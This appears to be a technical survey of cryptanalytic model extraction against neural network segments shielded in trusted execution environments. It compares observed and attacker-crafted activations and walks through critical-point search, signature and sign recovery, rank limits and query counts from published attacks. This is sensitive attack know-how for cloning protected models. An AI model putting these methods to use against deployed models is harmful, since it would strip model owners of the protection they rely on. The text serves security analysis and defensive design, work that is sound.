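# Do crafted intermediate activations make a shielded neural network segment easier to clone?

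## What is a shielded network segment, and what can be fed into it?

A shielded network segment is a group of consecutive neural network layers that runs inside secure hardware, where the rest of the device cannot read its weights. The layers before and after it run in ordinary memory, where whoever controls the device can inspect and change them. Researchers have proposed splitting networks this way so a company can put a model on a customer's phone, camera or sensor without giving away a complete copy.

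Even if the weights are secret, someone who can send numbers into the segment and read what comes back may be able to build a replacement that behaves the same way, which researchers call model extraction. A customer of an ordinary prediction service can choose only the network's input, such as a photograph. A shielded segment instead takes in the outputs of earlier layers, which run outside the shield. Whoever controls the device can skip those layers and feed the segment any array of numbers, including arrays that no photograph would produce. Whether this reduces the number of queries needed to copy the segment depends on what sort of copy the attacker wants and on some details of the set-up.

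### Layers and activations

A neural network computes its answer in stages. Each layer takes an array of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases. A fixed nonlinear function then acts on every entry of the result. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, write the weights-and-biases part of layer j as

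f_j(x) = A^(j) x + b^(j)

and the network as a chain of such maps with the nonlinear function σ between them:

f = f_(k+1) ∘ σ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ f_2 ∘ σ ∘ f_1,

where the circle means "applied after". Training fixes the matrices A and the biases b. These are the secrets that an owner wants to keep.

The array that one layer passes to the next is called an activation tensor, where "tensor" just means an array of a given shape. For example, a network that recognizes handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels receives 784 numbers as input. If its first layer has 128 neurons, that layer passes 128 numbers to the second. Each neuron has its own row of weights and its own bias, and produces one entry of the activation tensor.

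The most thoroughly studied nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as σ(x) = max(x, 0). A neuron whose weighted sum is 3 outputs 3, and one whose sum is −4 outputs 0. As long as no neuron switches between off and on, the whole network acts as a single affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The extraction method of Carlini and colleagues depends on this, and they concede that an activation function without straight pieces would defeat it. This limits the theory's reach, because many language models, including GPT-2, use smooth functions.

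### Why shield only some of the layers?

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area of a processor and its memory that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. On servers, the processor also encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to main memory, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Phones and small devices mostly use TrustZone, a technology from the chip designer Arm that divides the system into a Secure World and a Normal World.

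The simplest way to protect a model would be to run all of it inside secure memory, but on small hardware it often does not fit. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) puts the secure memory of a low-end microcontroller at tens of kilobytes, while even compact networks need orders of magnitude more. For phones and similar devices, *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) gives a limit of about 16 mebibytes. Desktop processors once had the same problem at a larger scale. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used Intel's enclaves, which had 128 MB of protected memory, while the image classifier VGG16 needed 550 MB. The enclave was also slow, and an unprotected graphics processor ran the same networks at least 50 times faster.

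Both obstacles have largely gone in data centres. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that running complete Llama 2 language models inside server enclaves reduced throughput by less than 10% on Intel processors and by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 graphics processors. On the newer Blackwell generation, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1–3% for a well-configured system, but 30–40% for software with stock settings. An owner who can shield a whole model with so little slowdown has little reason to split it. But ANSSI observes that manufacturers now restrict these newer extensions to their server products, so splitting is still useful mainly on customers' devices. Even there, it is not the only option, since *SoK*, a survey of on-device AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026),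 describes two systems, TZ-LLM and FlexServe, that run entire language models under TrustZone on mobile hardware.

Designers who split a network disagree about where to cut it. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists one system that shields the shallow layers nearest the input (Serdab), one that shields intermediate layers (AegisDNN) and one that shields the deep layers nearest the output (DarkneTZ). The choice depends on which attack the designer wants to prevent. Mo and colleagues worried about membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data, and the last layers leak most of that information. Hiding the output layer alone reduced the attack to random guessing, with a 3% performance overhead. They didn't measure how hard the hidden layers would be to clone, so their result is little evidence on that question. Mao and colleagues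 object that all such cuts leave the unshielded layers completely exposed.

### What the enclave guarantees

In DarkneTZ, an application in the Normal World computes the open layers in order, places the last one's activation in a shared memory buffer, and issues a command. A trusted application in the Secure World then reads the activation and continues the computation. The final prediction also returns through shared memory. Mo and colleagues assume an adversary with full access to the Normal World, including its operating system. Such an adversary can read the buffer, and nothing in this sequence prevents the adversary from overwriting the buffer before issuing the command.

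Enclaves normally work this way. Intel warns in its developer guide for SGX enclaves that the untrusted side supplies every input and that an attacker may call any of an enclave's functions, in any order, with any parameters. It therefore tells programmers to check the size and type of each input. An activation tensor with the right number of entries in the right format passes both checks whatever values it contains, so a designer who wants stricter checks has to add them.

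Remote attestation does not prevent an attacker from feeding made-up activations into the enclave either. In attestation, the hardware signs a report containing a fingerprint of the enclave's code, so that a remote party can verify which program is running. ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its analysis because TrustZone lacks this feature, though designers can build attestation on top of it, and Kiri and colleagues use TrustZone this way. They note that attestation establishes what software a device has installed but gives no assurance about what the device computes afterwards. A genuine enclave with unmodified code and weights will process a made-up activation exactly as it would a real one.

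From here on, we assume that the enclave keeps its contents secret, because an attacker who can read the weights directly doesn't need queries. Real enclaves have leaked information through timing and power consumption, and vendors don't promise protection against physical attacks.

### Three levels of access

Write the network as

f(x) = h(g(e(x))).

In this section, e stands for the open layers before the enclave, g for the shielded segment and h for the open layers after it. An input x becomes the activation z = e(x), the segment turns z into y = g(z), and h turns y into the prediction. If z has n entries, g accepts any point in ℝⁿ. The tensors that e can produce from permitted inputs form the reachable set, which may be a small part of ℝⁿ. For example, if e ends in a ReLU, no permitted input produces a negative entry in z.

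A query consists of one tensor sent to the segment and the output the segment returns. Attackers can differ in how much they control that tensor.

With input-only access, the attacker picks x and learns nothing about z, like a user of a remote prediction service. With boundary observation, the attacker still picks a permitted x but also reads the natural activation z that it produces. Anyone who controls a split device can easily do this by logging the output of e or rerunning e elsewhere. With boundary choice, the attacker writes z directly and may use crafted activations, including ones that no x would produce.

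An attacker with boundary choice can still send only natural activations, so wider access cannot raise the minimum number of queries needed to make a given copy. It may lower that number a great deal or leave it unchanged. This holds only for the best possible strategy, and a particular copying method could easily do worse with unnatural activations than with natural ones.

On a split device, the most important comparison is between boundary observation and boundary choice, because an attacker who controls the device can already observe the boundary. With boundary choice, the attacker can also send tensors outside the reachable set, and no longer has to search for an x that produces a wanted z inside it. Only queries count in the comparison, and skipping that search does not by itself reduce the number of queries needed to copy the segment.

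The enclave's replies also differ between designs. If h runs outside the enclave, y has to leave in readable form, and the attacker gets the segment's output tensor. If h also runs inside, only the final prediction comes out. Mo and colleagues normalise the scores before returning them, and Mao and colleagues return only a class label. An output tensor with 512 entries gives the attacker 512 measured numbers per query, while a label drawn from 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits. Carlini and colleagues assume complete, high-precision outputs for their main attack, so its query counts do not apply to an enclave that returns only labels.

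### What counts as a copy?

Suppose the attacker builds a substitute segment ĝ and puts it between the open layers, giving f̂(x) = h(ĝ(e(x))). How good the substitute has to be depends on the attacker's goal, and *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three possible goals.

Task accuracy is the probability that the copy answers correctly on examples from the real task. It is the easiest goal, because the copy need not reproduce the original's mistakes. Fidelity is the probability that the copy and the original give the same answer, right or wrong, on inputs from some chosen distribution. If the original mistakes a particular husky for a wolf, an accurate copy answers "husky" and a faithful one answers "wolf". Someone who wants a free product cares about accuracy, while someone who plans to study the copy to find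 the original's weak spots needs fidelity.

Functional equivalence asks for the same output on every input. Since computers round numbers, Carlini and colleagues allow a tolerance and call two functions (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if

Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

In words, the outputs differ by no more than ε except on a fraction δ of the set.

Whether a substitute counts as a clone of a shielded segment depends on the choice of S. A substitute can match g on the whole reachable set and be very wrong elsewhere. No user of the assembled network would notice, but somebody who reused the block behind different early layers might. A claim to have cloned the segment is therefore incomplete until it names the set. Requiring equivalence on all of ℝⁿ favours boundary choice, because no other kind of access allows tests outside the reachable set.

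Jagielski and colleagues note that natural inputs tend to lie near a low-dimensional surface, which makes fidelity much easier to achieve than equivalence. They also prove that an attacker who can choose any input may still need a very large number of queries to make an equivalent copy. They construct a family of two-layer networks of width 3k whose output is nonzero on at most a fraction p^(−k) of the input space, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. An attacker has to query that region to learn what happens there, and in the worst case finding it takes on the order of p^k queries. With 256 possible values and k = 4, that is more than four billion. A trained segment may be nothing like these networks, but any general guarantee of extraction with few queries depends on that assumption.

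An attacker cannot fully recover the weights, however many queries they make. For example, a ReLU neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 6 has a weighted sum of 3 on the input (3, 4) and contributes 18 to the next layer. Tripling the incoming weights and bias and cutting the outgoing weight to 2 raises the sum to 9 but leaves the contribution at 18. The same cancellation happens on every input and for every positive factor, because ReLU satisfies max(cx, 0) = c·max(x, 0) when c > 0. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, also leaves the network's output unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an attacker can at best identify the family of networks that share one behaviour. In a shielded segment, these ambiguities affect only the hidden neurons inside it. The output of e fixes the order and scale of the entries in z, and an attacker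 who reads y directly knows the order and scale of its entries too.

For a fixed goal, with its set S and tolerances, and a fixed choice of what the enclave returns, let N_obs be the smallest number of queries that achieves the goal with boundary observation, and N_free the smallest number with boundary choice. N_free is never larger than N_obs, so the question is when it is smaller and by how much. The answer would help defenders set query limits. For example, the system that Kiri and colleagues built lets a model's provider cap the number of inferences a device may run, but leaves the provider to choose the cap.

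## Why is a hidden layer harder to recover when its inputs can be set only through earlier layers?

Attacks that aim for functional equivalence usually rebuild a network one layer at a time, starting at the input. Once attackers have recovered the first few layers, they can compute the inputs to the next layer, but they can set those inputs only by choosing x. An attacker faces much the same restriction when a shielded segment sits behind open layers. The difficulties these attacks have with deeper layers are therefore a good guide to what an attacker with boundary observation would face, and to what boundary choice might remove.

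### Slopes and kinks

As long as no neuron switches, a ReLU network is a single affine map. To write that map out, let I^(j) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron in layer j that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Then

f(x) = A^(k+1) I^(k) A^(k) … I^(1) A^(1) x + β = Γx + β,

where β collects the effects of all the biases. A linear region is a part of input space where one such formula holds throughout. In the neighbouring region some neuron has switched, so Γ and β are different. The output doesn't jump at the border, but its slope usually changes. A critical point is an input on such a border at which exactly one neuron is switching.

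*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network with two inputs, x and y, to show what an attacker can learn about the first hidden layer. One neuron in that layer computes 0.5x + 2y − 5, which is zero at (2, 2). Near that point, the network's output is 2x + 2y + 3 where the neuron is off and 1.5x + 8 where it is on. Subtracting the off slopes, (2, 2), from the on slopes, (1.5, 0), gives (−0.5, −2). This is the neuron's own weights, (0.5, 2), multiplied by −1, the strength of its connection to the output. The other neurons' contributions cancel in the subtraction because none of them switched.

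The attacker doesn't know the factor of −1, so they can learn from the difference in slopes only that the second weight is four times the first. The ratios between a neuron's weights are its signature. The attacker can then work out the bias, because the weighted sum plus the bias must be zero at the critical point. If the attacker writes the weights as (1, 4), the bias must be −(1·2 + 4·2) = −10, and all three numbers are twice the true ones.

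To find critical points, Carlini and colleagues pick a line through input space and measure the output's slope at two places on it. If the slopes differ, at least one neuron switches in between. They predict where by extending the two straight pieces until they cross. In the example, along the line x = 2, the output is 2y + 7 just below the border and a constant 11 just above it, so the pieces cross at y = 2. They then check the prediction with one more query at the crossing. If several neurons switch in the interval, the output there usually differs from the predicted value, and the attacker halves the interval and tries again.

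### What reaches a deeper layer

In the first hidden layer, the attacker can nudge one input at a time and read off the weights one by one. Deeper layers receive only what the earlier layers let through. Write Γ^(i−1) for the matrix that carries small changes in the network's input to the input of layer i. A nudge Δ to x arrives at layer i as Γ^(i−1)Δ. At a critical point of neuron k in that layer, Carlini and colleagues showed that

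[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε = c · |A_k · Γ^(i−1)Δ|,

where ε is a small step, A_k is the neuron's row of weights and c depends on the later layers. The left side is something the attacker can measure with three queries. It shows how the weights respond to the changes that arrive, and nothing about how they would respond to other changes.

Changing a single pixel moves many of the hidden layer's inputs at once, so the attacker can't read off one weight at a time. Instead, the attacker tries many small random changes to the image and solves a system of linear equations. This takes more computation, but it still works as long as the system has only one solution.

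Neurons that are off in the previous layer are a bigger problem, because they hide the weights attached to them. Suppose the previous layer outputs (3, 0, 2), and a neuron in the target layer has weights (2, 5, −1) and bias −4. Its weighted sum is 6 + 0 − 2 − 4 = 0, so this is a critical point. The sum would still be zero if the middle weight were −50. Small changes to x don't help, because a neuron that is well below its threshold keeps outputting zero while the other two outputs change. The attacker learns the ratio of the first and third weights but nothing about the second. Carlini and colleagues expect about half of the previous layer's outputs to be zero at a typical input, so a typical critical point hides about half of the target neuron's weights.

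Another critical point of the same neuron can supply the missing entry. When the previous layer outputs (0, 1, 1), the sum is 5 − 1 − 4 = 0, and the attacker gets the ratio of the second and third weights. The two partial signatures might be (1, ?, −0.5) and (?, 1, −0.2). Multiplying the second by 2.5 makes the third entries match, so the combined signature is (1, 2.5, −0.5), which equals the true weights divided by 2.

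The attacker doesn't know in advance that both points belong to the same neuron. If two partial signatures share at least two entries, the attacker can check whether the ratios agree. The TraintoDefend defence interferes with this matching by changing how similar the neurons' weights are, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents a way around it.

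An attacker cannot recover some weights, however many critical points it collects. Liu and colleagues call a weight unreachable if the previous-layer neuron it comes from is off at every critical point of the target neuron, even though both neurons are on together for some other inputs. They tested this on a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs, eight hidden layers of eight neurons each and one output. When they doubled the number of critical points from 3,000 to 6,000 for each layer after the first, the number of weights missed for lack of queries fell from 11 to 5, but all eight unreachable weights were still missing. The share of the input space on which the copy needed none of the missing weights rose only from 74.1% to 74.8%.

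An attacker who can set a hidden layer's inputs only through earlier layers loses more control when inputs are stuck at zero or can only move together than from being unable to make them negative. Early papers attributed the loss of control to the missing negative values. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2020 that nobody can send a negative value into the second layer, because a ReLU never outputs one. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues likewise wrote in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) that full control ends after the first hidden layer, because its ReLUs make that layer impossible to invert. This restriction to non-negative values is fairly mild by itself, since the attacker may still be able to nudge each input up or down if all of them are comfortably above zero.

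### Too few independent nudges

When a neuron outputs zero, the attacker can't recover the weights that multiply its output, but they know which weights are missing because they can compute which neurons are off. If the small changes to the input are not varied enough, the attacker may instead recover wrong weights that seem correct.

Suppose three neurons are on in the layer just before the target layer, but only two are on in the layer before that. All changes then pass through two numbers, u and v, and might arrive at the target layer as (u, v, u + v). A neuron with weights (2, 5, −1) responds with 2u + 5v − (u + v) = u + 4v, and so does a neuron with weights (1, 4, 0). An attacker therefore can't distinguish the two neurons by making small changes near this critical point.

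Liu and colleagues state the general condition for recovering the weights of layer i. Let s be the number of neurons that are on in layer i−1 at the critical point, and let r be the rank of Γ^(i−1), which is the number of independent directions in which the attacker can move the input of layer i. The equations have a unique solution only if r = s. If r < s, infinitely many sets of weights fit the measurements. The rank can't be larger than the number of neurons that are on in any earlier layer, so a layer with few neurons on limits the rank for every layer after it.

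They estimate the probability of failure as

P(r < s) = 1 − P(X ≥ s)^(i−1).

Here X is the number of neurons that are on in a layer, treated as random, and P(X ≥ s) is the chance that at least s are on. For example, if that chance is 0.6, the attack fails at 78% of critical points in layer 4 and 97% in layer 8. This model is rough because it treats the layers as independent and alike, and because the exponent counts layer i−1, which has s neurons on by definition. Still, it shows why the original method worked on shallow networks but broke down on slightly deeper ones.

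*Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) studies networks that return several numbers at once, as a shielded segment may do, and still needs the same rank condition. It treats a partial signature as less serious than insufficient rank, which can prevent the attacker from recovering the neuron's signature at all.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured how quickly the rank falls in an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and ten outputs. Averaged over 10,000 random inputs, the rank of the map from the network input was 127 after the first hidden layer, 80 after the second, 71 after the third and 68 from the fourth onwards. The rank doesn't halve at every layer because each weight matrix mixes the surviving directions before the next ReLU removes some entries. Near a typical network input, an attacker could therefore move the fifth layer's 256-entry input in only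 about 68 independent directions.

Liu and colleagues found a way to recover much of the missing information without better access. In the example above, the measurements leave a whole line of candidates, (2, 5, −1) + t(1, 1, −1), where t can be any number. At another critical point of the same neuron, different earlier neurons are on, so changes might arrive as (u, v, u − v) instead. The candidates are then (2, 5, −1) + t(1, −1, −1). Apart from a common scale factor, only the true weights are on both lines. Liu and colleagues intersect the candidates from pairs of critical points in this way. They require more equations than unknowns, so that points from two different neurons will almost never appear to share a solution.

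In layer 4 of the 784-8(8)-1 network, the original method had a uniquely solvable system at only about 6% of critical points. With the intersections, at least 90% were usable. The attacker has the same access in both cases, so most of the failure came from the method, which did not combine the information available in different linear regions. Estimates of how much boundary choice saves should use the improved method as their baseline, because comparing against the 2020 attack would exaggerate the benefit.

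### Recovering the signs

A signature still leaves each neuron's sign unknown. For example, weights (1, 4) with bias −10 give the same critical points as weights (−1, −4) with bias 10. But the first version is on where the second is off, so the attacker has to find out which is right before moving to the next layer.

An attacker can easily find the side of a critical point on which a neuron is off if they can move that neuron's weighted sum while holding the other neurons in its layer still. Starting at the critical point, they push the sum slightly up and then slightly down. The push that leaves the network's output unchanged is toward the off side. In deeper layers, the attacker often can't move one sum alone. Carlini and colleagues then had to try every combination of signs in a layer, or 2^d combinations for d neurons. They copied a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons in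 under an hour, using about 3 million queries, but their deepest example had three hidden layers with only 20, 10 and 10 neurons.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exhaustive search. The attacker chooses an ordinary input and nudges it slightly, once for each neuron in the layer. Each nudge gives a linear equation whose unknowns are how strongly each neuron affects the output at that input. A strength of zero means the neuron is off, and the attacker finds the sign of its recovered weights by checking whether they predict this. For example, the weights (1, 4) and bias −10 give a sum of 5 at the point (3, 3), so the neuron should be on. If it is off, all three numbers need to be reversed. This takes d + 1 queries for a layer of d neurons, but it works only if the attacker can move the layer's input in at least d independent directions.

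For layers without that much control, the attacker uses a statistical test called the neuron wiggle. Starting from a critical point, the attacker applies the nudge that moves the target neuron's sum the most, once in each direction. The output should usually change more on the side where the neuron is on. Other neurons in the layer also respond and can hide the difference, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes a majority vote. By a rough estimate in the paper, being able to move the layer's input in only d of n directions multiplies the signal by √(d/n) and leaves the noise about the same. With 68 of 256 directions, the signal is about half as strong as it would be under full control.

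Controlling the layer's inputs directly greatly reduces the number of queries this step needs. For a layer of 256 neurons, solving the equations takes 257 queries, while the wiggle test, at three queries per critical point, takes 153,600, not counting the search for the critical points. On the 256-neuron-wide classifier, the wiggle test got only ten of 2,048 signs wrong at first, all where the vote was close, and the whole sign recovery would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer. However, Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had every signature. Foerster and colleagues later benchmarked the full procedure, and Liu and colleagues report that signature recovery was the bottleneck, having recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in layer 4 after 36 hours on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

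Liu and colleagues also reduced the need for control in sign recovery. They use the neurons whose wiggle-test results have the highest confidence to supply the missing equations. They then add equations from nearby linear regions in which the later layers behave the same way. On the 784-8(8)-1 network, the wiggle test alone got every sign right only in layers 6 and 7, while the combined method got every sign right in layers 2 to 8. Both methods were tested with correct values for the earlier layers.

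An enclave that returns only a label makes recovery harder, because the attacker can't measure slopes directly and has to study how the boundary between two labels bends. Even so, *Normal Alignment* (2026) recovers all the signs in polynomial time, without trying every combination. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete attacks on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, with copies that matched the originals' labels on over 98% of random inputs. Collecting the necessary boundary points still takes a large number of queries.

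Keeping the number and width of the layers secret doesn't necessarily help either. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds a layer's width by guessing one neuron, then increasing the guess until a test shows it is right. One test partly recovers the next layer, where surplus neurons get weights of zero if the guess is too high. Another uses the clean pushes described above, which work only when no layer is wider than the one before it. On a network with 80 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, the push test needed about 560,000 queries and the zero-weight test about 3.2 million. The zero-weight test has to partly recover the next layer for every guess, so part of that gap is unrelated to control.

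### Errors and stray critical points

In exact arithmetic, an attacker could recover one layer after another without losing precision. But computers round numbers, and measuring a slope means subtracting two nearly equal outputs, which magnifies the rounding error. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10^−6 in the first layer's weights grew to about 10^−4 in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. So after recovering each layer, they find more critical points for every neuron and solve for its weights again. In their tests, this reduced the relative error from about 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better.

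Liu and colleagues attacked a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. When they gave the attack perfect copies of all earlier layers, it recovered at least 93% of the weights that could affect the output in each layer after the third. When the attack had to rely on its own copies, it stopped at layer 7, where it found only 12 of the 16 signatures, and those with low precision. A complete attack on the narrower 784-8(8)-1 network, which has about 6,800 parameters, took nearly 300 million queries and produced a copy whose relative error was at most 3 × 10^−5 on three quarters of the input space. That input space allowed every pixel to take any value from −1,000 to 1,000. An attacker who has to send permitted images would have much less room to look for critical points.

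An attacker also can't tell from a critical point alone which layer it belongs to. Carlini and colleagues expected points from deeper layers to give inconsistent signatures, which the attacker could discard. Liu and colleagues showed that this fails when two critical points of a deeper neuron activate the same neurons in the layers between it and the target layer. The two points then give matching signatures, and the attacker adds a nonexistent neuron to the target layer. This matters less in wide networks, where such coincidences are rare. In layer 4 of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons each, only 3 of the 189 candidate neurons with more than two matching points came from the wrong layer.

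### Setting the segment's input directly

For a shielded segment, boundary observation already removes some of these problems. The attacker can read the open layers and so knows Γ exactly, which means work on the segment's first hidden layer starts with no inherited error. Boundary choice can't improve on that, but it gives the attacker control over the input.

Suppose the segment begins by multiplying z by a matrix of weights. With boundary choice, the attacker can slightly change any entry of z, even one that is zero, without changing the others. This lets the attacker move z in all n directions, so the rank is always full, and a single critical point gives a neuron's complete signature without any merging of partial ones. Every weight is reachable, and every neuron with at least one nonzero weight has critical points somewhere in ℝⁿ. The attacker still encounters critical points from deeper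 layers, but they are easier to recognise because a neuron in the first hidden layer switches along one flat surface that runs through the whole space, while a deeper neuron's surface bends where it crosses those of earlier neurons.

The signs are also easy to recover if the segment's first hidden layer has no more neurons than z has entries. If it has more, even full control of z gives too few directions to solve for all the signs at once, so the attacker needs the wiggle test or a similar method. Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried the wiggle test on a network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons. It recovered every sign in the first two hidden layers, and they used a separate method for the last one.

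The second hidden layer of the segment receives the output of a ReLU, so its inputs again can be zero but not negative. How much this matters depends on whether the first hidden layer has more neurons than inputs. If it doesn't, the attacker can usually solve for a z that produces any list of positive numbers. For example, the attacker can give the earlier neuron with weights (2, 5, −1) and bias −4 the input (1, 1, 3). Its sum is then 2 + 5 − 3 − 4 = 0 and no entry is zero, so the attacker can again recover the whole signature from one point.

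No nonnegative inputs can switch off a neuron with weights (2, 1, 3) and bias 1. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) calls such neurons persistent and shows that an attacker can't recover their sign or bias. The copy doesn't need either one, because the attacker can leave out the ReLU of a neuron that never switches and treat the neuron as part of the surrounding linear map.

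If the first hidden layer expands its input, the rank problem returns. With 100 entries in z and 200 neurons, the attacker can move the second layer's input in at most 100 directions. Wherever more than 100 of those neurons are on, the equations for a second-layer neuron have no unique solution, and the attacker must intersect candidates from several critical points, as Liu and colleagues do. From the third layer onwards, control can shrink even if no layer expands, because there may be no set of nonnegative first-layer outputs that produces the input the attacker wants. Errors also start to build up again, since the attacker now depends on their own estimates of the segment's earlier layers.

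All these experiments used fully connected ReLU networks with at most 256 neurons in a hidden layer, although Shen and colleagues cite attacks from 2026 on convolutional networks and on other activation functions. For networks like those Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured, adding open layers in front of the segment makes little difference after the first few, because the rank levels off at about 68. Near a typical input, an attacker who can only observe the boundary can therefore move z in about 68 of its 256 directions, while one who writes z directly can move it in all 256. But the available directions change from one linear region to another, so the observer can partly compensate by collecting critical points in more regions, which takes more queries.

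## How many queries are needed when the segment's inputs can be set freely?

An attacker who can feed any tensor into the segment still has to learn every weight that affects its output, and each reply contains a limited number of values. Dividing the number of unknown weights by the number of values in a reply gives a rough target for the number of queries. Published methods come within a small factor of this target for a segment with one hidden layer that returns a single number, but they need far more queries than this when the segment returns a whole tensor.

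### An affine block

The easiest segment to copy has no activation function inside it, so y = Az + b for some matrix A and list of constants b. If z has d entries, d + 1 queries are enough. The attacker first sends a tensor of zeros and gets b back. Then, for each entry of z, they send a tensor with a 1 in that entry and zeros elsewhere, and subtract b from the reply to get one column of A. For example, suppose a block returns (1, 4) for the input (0, 0), (3, 3) for (1, 0) and (1, 9) for (0, 1). Then b is (1, 4) and the columns of A are (2, −1) and (0, 5). The number of outputs doesn't affect the number of queries, because every reply includes all of them.

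Fewer queries can't give an exact copy on the whole space. Any d points lie on a common hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension less than the space. Some affine function is zero on that hyperplane and nonzero everywhere else. Adding it to the block would leave all d replies unchanged.

Crafted activations don't necessarily save queries here. The attacker can use any d + 1 points that don't share a hyperplane and solve a system of linear equations. If the natural activations include d + 1 such points, then N_obs and N_free are both d + 1. Crafted activations may still give a more accurate answer, because natural activations that almost share a hyperplane produce equations that magnify rounding errors.

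*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) uses the same d + 1 queries inside a single linear region of a ReLU network, with steps small enough that no neuron switches on or off. An attacker couldn't copy a whole network one region at a time, because a layer of 128 neurons with 64 inputs can divide the input space into more than 10^38 regions. But the same 128 neurons produce all of those regions, so the attacker needs to learn only the neurons.

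### Counting the unknowns in a hidden layer

A segment with 64 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and 64 outputs has 16,576 parameters. The hidden layer has 64 × 128 = 8,192 weights and 128 biases, and the output layer has another 8,192 weights and 64 biases. Rescaling a hidden neuron doesn't change the segment's output, so one parameter per hidden neuron is redundant and 16,448 unknowns remain. Each reply contains 64 numbers, so about 257 queries would give as many equations as unknowns.

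If the segment returned a single number instead, it would have 8,449 parameters, or 8,321 after the same subtraction, and the attacker would need about 8,321 queries. Returning the whole tensor cuts the target by a factor of about 32. For any segment with one hidden layer of h neurons and equally many inputs and outputs, the target is 2h + 1 queries. It doesn't depend on the number of inputs and outputs, because adding them increases the unknowns and the values returned per query in the same proportion.

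Subtracting one parameter per hidden neuron is correct only if the network has no other continuous redundancy. This can be checked with the functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the parameters can change the function. It equals the largest possible rank, over all parameters and finite sets of inputs, of the matrix that records how each output responds to each parameter. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that the functional dimension equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons whenever the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two. However, they also construct particular networks whose parameters can vary in further ways without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the network computes that function.

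The figure of 257 doesn't come with a method for choosing the queries or solving the equations. A poor choice could easily fail, because an attacker learns nothing about a neuron that is off at all 257 inputs. The figure also isn't a strict lower bound. An attacker might need fewer queries if an approximate copy is enough, or if they know the weights are 8-bit integers, which leaves only finitely many possibilities to rule out.

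The count is also the same for natural and crafted activations, because 257 of either kind give the same number of equations. If crafted activations have an advantage, it must come from equations that are more informative or easier to solve.

### Methods with a guarantee

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that a constant times dh log(h/δ) queries are enough to copy a network with d inputs and h hidden neurons exactly, with a failure probability of at most δ. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and repeatedly halves an interval on it to find where the network's slopes change. Each step takes about d queries, because the attacker measures the slopes in all d directions. The changes in slope give every neuron's weights up to sign, and 2h more queries, sent in pairs x and −x, settle the signs.

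The proof assumes a single output, no biases and linearly independent weight vectors. A layer can't have more linearly independent weight vectors than it has inputs, so the result doesn't cover a layer of 128 neurons with 64 inputs. The lack of biases also matters because it makes every neuron's hyperplane pass through the origin, so negating the input x flips every neuron's state.

Daniely and Granot allow biases and any number of hidden neurons, but still only one output. They assume instead that the network is in general position, which excludes coincidences such as two neurons that switch on the same hyperplane. Almost all networks meet this condition. A number ρ measures how close the network is to violating it. For example, the critical points along each axis must be at least ρ apart and within 1/ρ of the origin. The method then needs O(h log(1/ρ) + hd) queries.

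The attacker moves along one axis of the input space, where each neuron switches exactly once, and finds the h critical points by binary search. The attacker then uses d + 1 queries on each side of every critical point to recover the local affine maps, and subtracts one map from the other to get the neuron's weights and bias up to sign.

Even with full control of z, an attacker can't solve for all the signs at once when there are 128 neurons and 64 inputs, but here they don't need the signs. ReLU satisfies max(s, 0) − max(−s, 0) = s for every s, so reversing a neuron's sign changes the network only by an affine function. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 4) and bias −10 differs from its reversed version by x + 4y − 10. The errors from all the wrongly signed neurons add up to one affine function, which the attacker can find with d + 1 more queries and add to the copy. The copy then gives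 the same output as the original everywhere, although it has an extra affine term.

For the 64-input, 128-neuron network with one output, the two local maps take 130 queries per neuron, or 16,640 in total. If ρ is about one in a million, finding each critical point takes about 90 queries, which adds roughly 11,000. The total is about 28,000 queries, between three and four times the target of 8,321. A network that comes closer to a coincidence would need longer searches, but the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ.

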